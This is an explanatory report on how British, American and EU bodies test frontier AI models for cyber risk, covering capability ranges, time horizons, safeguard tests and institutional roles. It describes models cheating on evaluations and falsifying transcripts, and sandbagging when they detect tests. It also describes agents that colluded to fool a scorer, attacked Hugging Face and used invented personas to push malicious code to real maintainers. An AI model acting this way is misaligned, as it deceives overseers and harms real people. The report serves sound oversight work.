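# How governments test AI models for cyber risk, and how the testing bodies relate to AI regulators

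## What it means for a government to test an AI model for cyber risk

When a government tests an AI model for cyber risk, its staff measure how much the model would help someone break into computer systems (a capability evaluation) and how well the protections around the model stop people from using it that way (a safeguard evaluation). Testers try to run both before the model's general release, as part of a pre-deployment evaluation, because a warning is most useful before the public has the model.

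The tests concern frontier models, the most capable models available or under development at a given time. Private companies, mostly in the United States, build these models, and EU law calls such companies providers. Britain, the United States and the European Union all want to learn about these models without relying only on what providers tell them. Britain does this through a research institute with no power over companies, the United States through voluntary tests led by security agencies, and the EU through a regulator.

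### What a model can do for an attacker and for a defender

Many break-ins start from a mistake in software. Security researchers call the mistake a vulnerability if an outsider could take advantage of it, and they call the code or input that does so an exploit. An attacker needs to find a vulnerability and develop an exploit for it, which are separate skills. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI warned against conflating them. For example, someone reading a program's code may discover a line that could corrupt the computer's memory, but developing an exploit requires working out the exact input that uses the mistake to cause a crash or run commands on someone else's machine.

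Intruders usually want more than access to one machine. To reach a company's customer records or backups, they have to move from computer to computer, gaining permissions along the way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such attacks as chains of dozens of steps that take human experts from many hours to weeks. A model that can carry out a whole chain by itself poses a different sort of risk from one that answers questions about hacking, because the person directing it no longer needs to know how each step works.

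Defenders want the same skills. A software company that finds a flaw before anyone else does can write a patch to fix it. A working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves engineers from chasing false alarms. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that their employer, the American company Anthropic, did not explicitly train the model to break into anything. Its abilities came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the gains that made it better at patching also made it better at attacking. A government therefore has to consider testing any strong general coding model, not just the products that companies sell for security work.

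Whether attackers or defenders gain more is disputed, and depends partly on timing. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people first feared, but they are now a mainstay of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same path eventually, after a rough period in which attackers may have the advantage.

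The analogy is weakest when it comes to repair. When Anthropic described its model in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers for now. Even after maintainers publish a patch, users take time to install it, and in the meantime a capable model can turn the now-public flaw into an exploit.

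### Three public jobs that go by the name of testing

Arguments about who should be in charge of testing AI models for cyber risk go wrong when people use "testing" to mean different jobs. Suppose a new model takes over a simulated company network with no human help. A scientist who tests models for the government will want to know how strong the result is, including whether it would hold against a network with people defending it and how far it goes beyond the last model. A lawyer at a regulator will ask whether the provider saw this coming and what it did about it. The head of security at a hospital will want to know whether the model could find vulnerabilities in the hospital's systems before a criminal does.

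Measuring an AI model's dangerous abilities is scientific work, usually done by a testing body, a public organisation that evaluates models' capabilities and safeguards and reports what it finds but has no power to compel or punish anyone. The template for such bodies is the UK's AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. The department took this position partly because evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a network during a test may still be able to do so.

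The department also gave two reasons for the state to do this testing. The first was that outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. This reason supports testing by any third-party evaluator (the usual term for a tester that is neither the provider nor the regulator), including a university or a private firm. The second reason, which is narrower but stronger for cyber risk, was that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

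A regulator decides whether a provider has met its legal duties. It is a public authority that applies the law to companies and can demand information from them or penalise them. The clearest example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general models under the EU's AI Act. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and puts extra safety duties on their providers, who must assess and reduce the serious dangers their models pose, including cyber misuse.

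A provider may be in full compliance even though its model performs alarmingly in a capability evaluation, because it found the danger itself and guarded against it. Another provider may have a less dangerous model but have skipped a required assessment. Still, a regulator can hardly judge whether a provider's precautions are adequate without knowing what the model can do. It can learn this from the provider, an outside evaluator, or its own tests.

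The hospital's question is one for a cybersecurity agency, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) or the EU's ENISA. These public bodies help government, business and the public protect their systems, mostly through warnings, technical advice and help after attacks. They also care about dangerous models. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". But when such an agency tries out a model for defenders, it wants to know whether the model does a particular security task well. The European Commission calls this "operational suitability" and keeps it separate from risk evaluation because, it says, the two need different skills and resources.

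One model can get very different results on the two questions. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, the same model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers already had. A tester worried about attackers would give more weight to the benchmarks, while a maintainer deciding which tool to pay for would reasonably look at the curl result.

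Each job usually falls to a particular kind of body, but some bodies do more than one. American security agencies defend networks and also help measure models' dangerous abilities. The British testing body publishes advice for defenders jointly with the NCSC. The European Commission, already the regulator, is paying for a new evaluation capacity and wants a separate platform where defenders can try out models. An organisation's current work is therefore a safer guide to its role than its name, especially because the names have changed.

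### From Bletchley to Mythos

Governments began testing AI models for cyber risk as part of a wider concern about AI's dangers. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On its last day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned a four-month-old government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new models before and after release for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed it. The institute immediately agreed to work with the US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore.

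In 2023, cyberattack was one of several kinds of misuse on the British testing body's list of risks, and it became more prominent as the list got shorter. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. That is only partly right, because the founding document made harm to society, including biased outputs and discrimination, one of four priorities for evaluation.

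The US government went further in June 2025 and removed "safety" from its institute's name without adding "security". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks". The statement listed cybersecurity first among these risks. CAISI was also to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, which could mean resisting some of what a European regulator might want to do.

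Cyber risk remained a concern through both of these changes, perhaps because it is comparatively easy to demonstrate, since testers can see whether a model gets into a practice network. It became the main concern on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). This general-purpose model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

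Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems first. Giving a model only to selected users under set conditions is called structured access. A few weeks later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company had been less concerned about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. AISI also tested the model and confirmed a marked advance in multi-step attacks, though on simulated networks with no active defenders.

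Some of the alarm was probably too strong. Epoch AI found a clear leap in the model's ability to write exploits but a much less certain one in its ability to find flaws, because Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The think tank IAPS, which urged governments to treat the model as a national security matter, noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had already shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025.

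Policy changed partly because of the size of the leap, and partly because a private company, Anthropic, had judged its own product too dangerous to sell openly and had then chosen who could have it. Anthropic was talking to American officials while it did this, but the European Commission complained of "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". A careful provider also could not hold the danger back for long. The AI Security Institute has found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

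In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before wider release. The order followed months of reported argument inside the administration, which A&O Shearman, in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, describes as a contest between fear of AI-assisted attacks and reluctance to regulate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from a largely hands-off approach, but noted that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a classified benchmark is used to determine which models are "covered frontier models", the order's term for those it applies to. By early August, the White House had the framework for the voluntary tests ready, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises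 voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

The Commission published its action plan on 7 July, and on 2 August it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. The plan was urgent because of Mythos, but the enforcement powers come from the AI Act itself, which was passed in 2024.

### The question that divides governments

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two new models. Britain's AISI had typically tested such models before their public release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

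AISI had no legal right to the models, so its access depended on the companies' consent. Now it seemed to depend on another government's consent as well. A regulator with a statutory right to demand access would have been in a more secure position, although providers might then show it only what the law requires. The American agencies saw the models early without compelling any company to share them, but what they learn from a classified benchmark may never reach hospitals in France or Britain.

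Governments disagree about who should test frontier models for cyber risk, and about whether developers should give testers access voluntarily or be legally required to. They also disagree about whether testers should serve their own country's security services, a regulator, or everyone who has a network to defend.

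## How cyber tests of AI models are run and what they have found

A cyber test starts with an assumption about who would attack what, and how much of the work they would leave to the model. The attacker might be a beginner asking a chatbot for help, or someone who has a model attack a company's network unsupervised. For the beginner, testers measure how much further people get with the model than without it. For the unsupervised attack, they test the model working alone, as AISI has done in its best-known tests.

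The scenario also sets where the attack begins. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company, the model already has access to the network and has to take over the rest of it. Success shows that the model can spread through a weak network, but not whether it could have broken in from outside.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The easiest tests to build are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles in which the tester hides a string of text (the flag) that the model can reach only by getting past the puzzle's security. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can run hundreds of attempts. AISI's puzzles are graded from non-expert to expert level and cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without seeing its source code.

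A model may have all of these skills and still fail to combine them, so AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines, to test whether it can. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

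The Last Ones has a deliberately planted weak route through it, so the task is guaranteed to have a solution. An intruder attacking a real company's network has no such guarantee. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, has a suite called FrontierCyber that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that some of the tasks may require the model to discover a new vulnerability. However, when a model fails such a task, the tester may not know whether there was anything to find.

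### The agent and its budget

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent that can attack a network, testers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. They also write the model's instructions, choose its tools and decide when to stop it. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look weaker than it is.

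A model's results depend heavily on its token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the harder puzzles and 100 million per attempt at a range. The model was still making progress on the ranges as it approached the limit.

To measure the most a model can do, testers also have to deal with its protections, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score zero however capable it is. Providers therefore let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In some tests AISI also gave models internet access, because a human attacker would have it.

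### Why testers repeat each test

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 out of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30% and no attempt affects another, a tester who tried only once would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and might conclude that it could not do the task. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

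Ten attempts are often enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to measure its success rate precisely. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved the same cyber range in 6 out of 10 attempts, but chance alone could explain the difference.

The 97% would not apply directly to a real break-in either. A failed attempt may alert someone who then closes the way in, which would make the next attempt harder. AISI's early ranges did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

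### Scoring, and models that cheat

A computer can check whether the model has submitted the right flag, and on a range testers can also count the steps it completed. Counting steps is useful when most attempts fail, because it distinguishes a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

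A model can submit a correct flag without solving the task as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined whether models tried to reach the goal by a route that the rules forbade or the task did not allow for. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the testing software to see whether it leaked the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models cheated, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

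When asked about their cheating, the models did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's researchers therefore read the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, before they publish a capability score. They say that to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published result. No tester could honestly promise much more, but reading transcripts takes time, and testers working before a release may have little of it. A typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

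### How to read a time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. Testers therefore gauge each task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. They plot the model's success rate against this time, fit a curve, and find the time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. That time is called the model's time horizon.

Take an invented model whose odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length:

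| Time a human expert needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

On the same data, this model has a time horizon of two hours at 50% success but only 30 minutes at 80%, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate. The hours measure how long tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or work on it all day.

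AISI mostly uses the 80% threshold. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could do tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the older rate would make horizons almost three times as long, and the newer one almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

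The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and a similar calculation by the research non-profit METR, for software tasks in general, gives 4.2 months. The figures for how long the tasks take people are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those.

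The trend also depends on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in this suite, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but AISI reported in July 2026 that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The estimate is therefore good evidence that progress is rapid, but weaker evidence of its exact speed.

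### From Mythos to Zero Energy

Before April 2025, no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time and became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10 attempts. If a government tests a model only once, its results may therefore be out of date for a later version with the same name.

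AISI had already concluded that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. The network has separate zones for corporate work, management and research, and its machines have automated protection. Nobody deliberately added a weakness for the model to exploit. The model had to gain administrative control of the research zone without any hints.

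AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are too many to put down to luck, but the model might still fail sometimes, since one with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

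The next day's headlines, including Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), said the test had taken about five hours. That was the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), citing AISI's technical paper, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares making a test with passing it. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on the same network, so we can't yet tell how the models compare with people.

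The cost is arguably more important than the speed. Even the median run cost less than many companies would pay a security consultant for an afternoon. The models also surprised AISI by forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

A faulty network setting made the test easier than its designers intended, because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The models still had no login details, but AISI accepts that they in effect started as intruders with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

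### Testing the safeguards

All three models attempted Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. Safeguard evaluations test what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Testers disguise requests that the provider forbids, then record how often the model gives real help and how much effort it took to get it. A disguise that works is called a jailbreak, and one that works for many different requests is a universal jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

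Providers run these tests too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 41% rate, at least one of the ten would almost certainly get through.

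In practice the attempts are not independent, because OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them. A refusal rate alone is therefore less informative than it seems. A government would also want to know how quickly the provider notices someone who keeps trying, and whether the test set includes the jailbreaks that determined attackers would use.

A good safeguard result applies only to the version that the testers examined. OpenAI, for example, offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security professionals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its protections, so for those models the capability score is a better guide to the risk than the safeguard result.

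### How much the scores prove

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), success at a task establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, meaning that the model can do at least that much. It is less clear how far the ability carries over to other settings. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. For example, AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting.

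The most serious objection to the range results is that nobody was defending the network. A company with a good security team may notice an intruder within minutes and disconnect the affected machine. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and its designers had turned off one of Windows' built-in security features because it worked badly on simulated machines. AISI agrees that the test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection or do damage on a live network, and it plans to add active defences.

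It also argues that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model might achieve more. That floor applies to networks like this one, and a defended network may still be beyond the model. However, many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, judged it possible and even likely that the latest models could break into some British companies.

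There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory on how well scores on a cyber range predict real harm. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. In December, *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (Euronews, 2026) listed the European Commission among institutions hit by AI-assisted attacks. Neither report settles the question. The strongest models have mostly been behind safeguards or restricted to selected users, so the lack of a surge in September does not show that these models would fail against real networks.

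Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out a model's full ability, lowers its scores. Testers raise budgets and improve scaffolds to counter this, but they can never be sure that they have found a model's best performance. This should worry governments most when a tester reports that a model cannot do something. Officials should then ask how hard the tester tried to get the model to do it.

Another problem is saturation, when models do so well on a test that it can no longer measure their ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's puzzle suite every time, even with the token limit, so AISI could not say how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed. Two models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, though it was supposed to remain difficult for some time. Testers are responding by building harder tests, and some already exist. On one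 of them, FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the top level, "Elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model.

Building harder tests works only as long as testers can build them faster than models improve. One test took five months to build and was useful for only one round, which is a bad sign, though AISI can reuse the range with defenders added. To keep measuring the most capable models, an institute will probably need to develop several ranges at once, which requires money and scarce experts.

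Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. AISI ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in one of its sealed test environments and found that it could name the institute, infer who was operating it and reconstruct a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite measures to prevent this. A model that detects a test could hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also refuse dangerous requests that it would answer in ordinary use, which would make its safeguards look better than they are.

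When a model can tell it is being tested, its failures and refusals are harder to trust, because it may be deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". A success like the one on Zero Energy is still fairly reliable evidence, since a model cannot fake breaking into a network except by cheating. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and testers can also make their environments more realistic. But the more a test resembles the real world, the more easily a model may confuse the two. In one of Irregular's tests, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

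### When a test reaches real systems

A much larger failure had occurred at OpenAI earlier in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a known vulnerability and has to build a working exploit for it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability could not be exploited. While looking for a way around this, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service that supplied them with software.

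About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They divided up the work of fooling the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

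METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. The main facts do not depend on subtle interpretation, because the investigators had the messages themselves.

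The incident weakens two assumptions behind these tests. Testers count repeated attempts as separate evidence, which is valid only if the agents cannot help each other. They also read transcripts to catch cheating, which works only if the transcripts are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, making it look as if they had run a different command. Testers therefore need to seal agents off from one another as well as from the internet, and to keep records that the agents cannot alter.

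AISI had its own failure two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two ranges, with internet access on and cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

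AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July. The activity had started on 25 July, but nobody was watching the test as it ran, so it went unnoticed until general security monitoring caught it. AISI had already had a warning from a case it described on 21 July, in which a model with an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Impossible or wrongly described tasks were involved in that case, in the July incident and in the attack on Hugging Face. They were not the only cause, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Still, checking that every task has a solution now looks like a safety measure as well as good science.

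An attack that escapes from a public tester's laboratory raises somewhat different stakes than one that escapes from a company's, because it comes from a government and may harm people in another country. The tester can also lose its access. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. AISI has no legal right to either, so it has good reason to show that it can contain what it tests.

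AISI's remedies are to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, to monitor tests live and block actions if necessary, and to check tasks more carefully. In October, American agencies led by the cyber agency CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance on securing test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. Tighter controls have a drawback, because Irregular maintains that some realistic scenarios need a controlled connection to the internet. But AISI kept the internet off throughout the Zero Energy test and the models built the tools they needed, so a tester can get an alarming result without internet access, at least with models this capable.

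## The British view: a state institute that tests but does not regulate

AISI, the institute behind The Last Ones and Zero Energy, is part of the British government but has no legal power over any company. It cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Ministers chose this arrangement. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak argued that only governments could properly assess the risk AI posed to national security. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", Business Recorder reported. The government would first build the capability to understand the models. Britain now has that capability but still has no law on frontier models.

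### From a taskforce to the centre of government

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who became the institute's chair. It spent its early years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government.

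The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister and to the people whose job is to promote AI. The same reorganisation gave the Cabinet Office the lead on getting civil servants to use AI, and created an AI Taskforce to pursue its benefits for economic growth. AISI could therefore come under pressure to play down a model's dangers, though its published work since July shows little sign of this.

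The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. For cyber tests, staff are probably scarcer than computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts at the Zero Energy network cost about $2,000 in total, but building the network took five months.

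According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gave no separate figure for testing, so it is unclear how much of the money will go to AISI.

AISI has had at least three directors in three years. Oliver Ilott was director when he and Jade Leung wrote *Our First Year*, which looks back on the institute's beginnings. By the end of 2025 the director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and by November 2026 it was Henry de Zoete. Leung, who had led a team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, left that post in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)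 says she will continue to advise the government. Turnover probably matters more at AISI than it would at a body with legal powers, because AISI relies on companies' trust to get access that a regulator could demand.

Some of AISI's researchers measure how much models can help with cyberattacks, while others try to get past models' safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* profile published in The Star, describes four experts using a custom algorithm to get around a chatbot's refusal and trick it into giving instructions for making anthrax. AISI's automated jailbreaks are part of this safeguard testing.

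AISI can turn to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, for knowledge of real attacks. Ilott and Leung recall the NCSC's early warning that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. The two bodies publish some advice for defenders together, and the NCSC helped with Zero Energy. The NCSC is not a regulator either, so neither body can order a developer to do anything.

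### How a model reaches the institute

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) access to models began as a political promise at the Bletchley summit, where tech companies agreed that governments should test their models before release (Newswav, *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*). AISI has since worked with individual developers, and in September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Little is public about the detailed terms, so outsiders mostly have to infer them from AISI's published research.

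AISI evidently gets more access than an ordinary customer. In 2025 it tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 to see how reliably the model did what people intended. Developers switch off their cyber filters for its tests. AISI also says companies give it privileged access to how they develop their models, and it sometimes does research with them. It worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from. They found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

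In return, the companies learn about weaknesses that criminals might otherwise find first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations. A company can fix these before its customers have the model. It can also tell customers that a government has tested the model, although AISI refuses to call any system safe.

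### Where the findings go

AISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or do nothing.

AISI also advises ministers, sometimes bluntly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. The letter was about loss of control rather than hacking, but it shows that AISI's advice can reach the prime minister quickly, and the public too if he chooses.

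The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced a survey that pooled two years of testing, including tests of cyber skills and safeguards. AISI also publishes findings about named models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the real target depends on. The report came days after the news that the White House had asked OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI, so AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill has not kept it from criticising them. It is harder to know whether AISI has softened or held back other findings.

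### The case for a tester without powers

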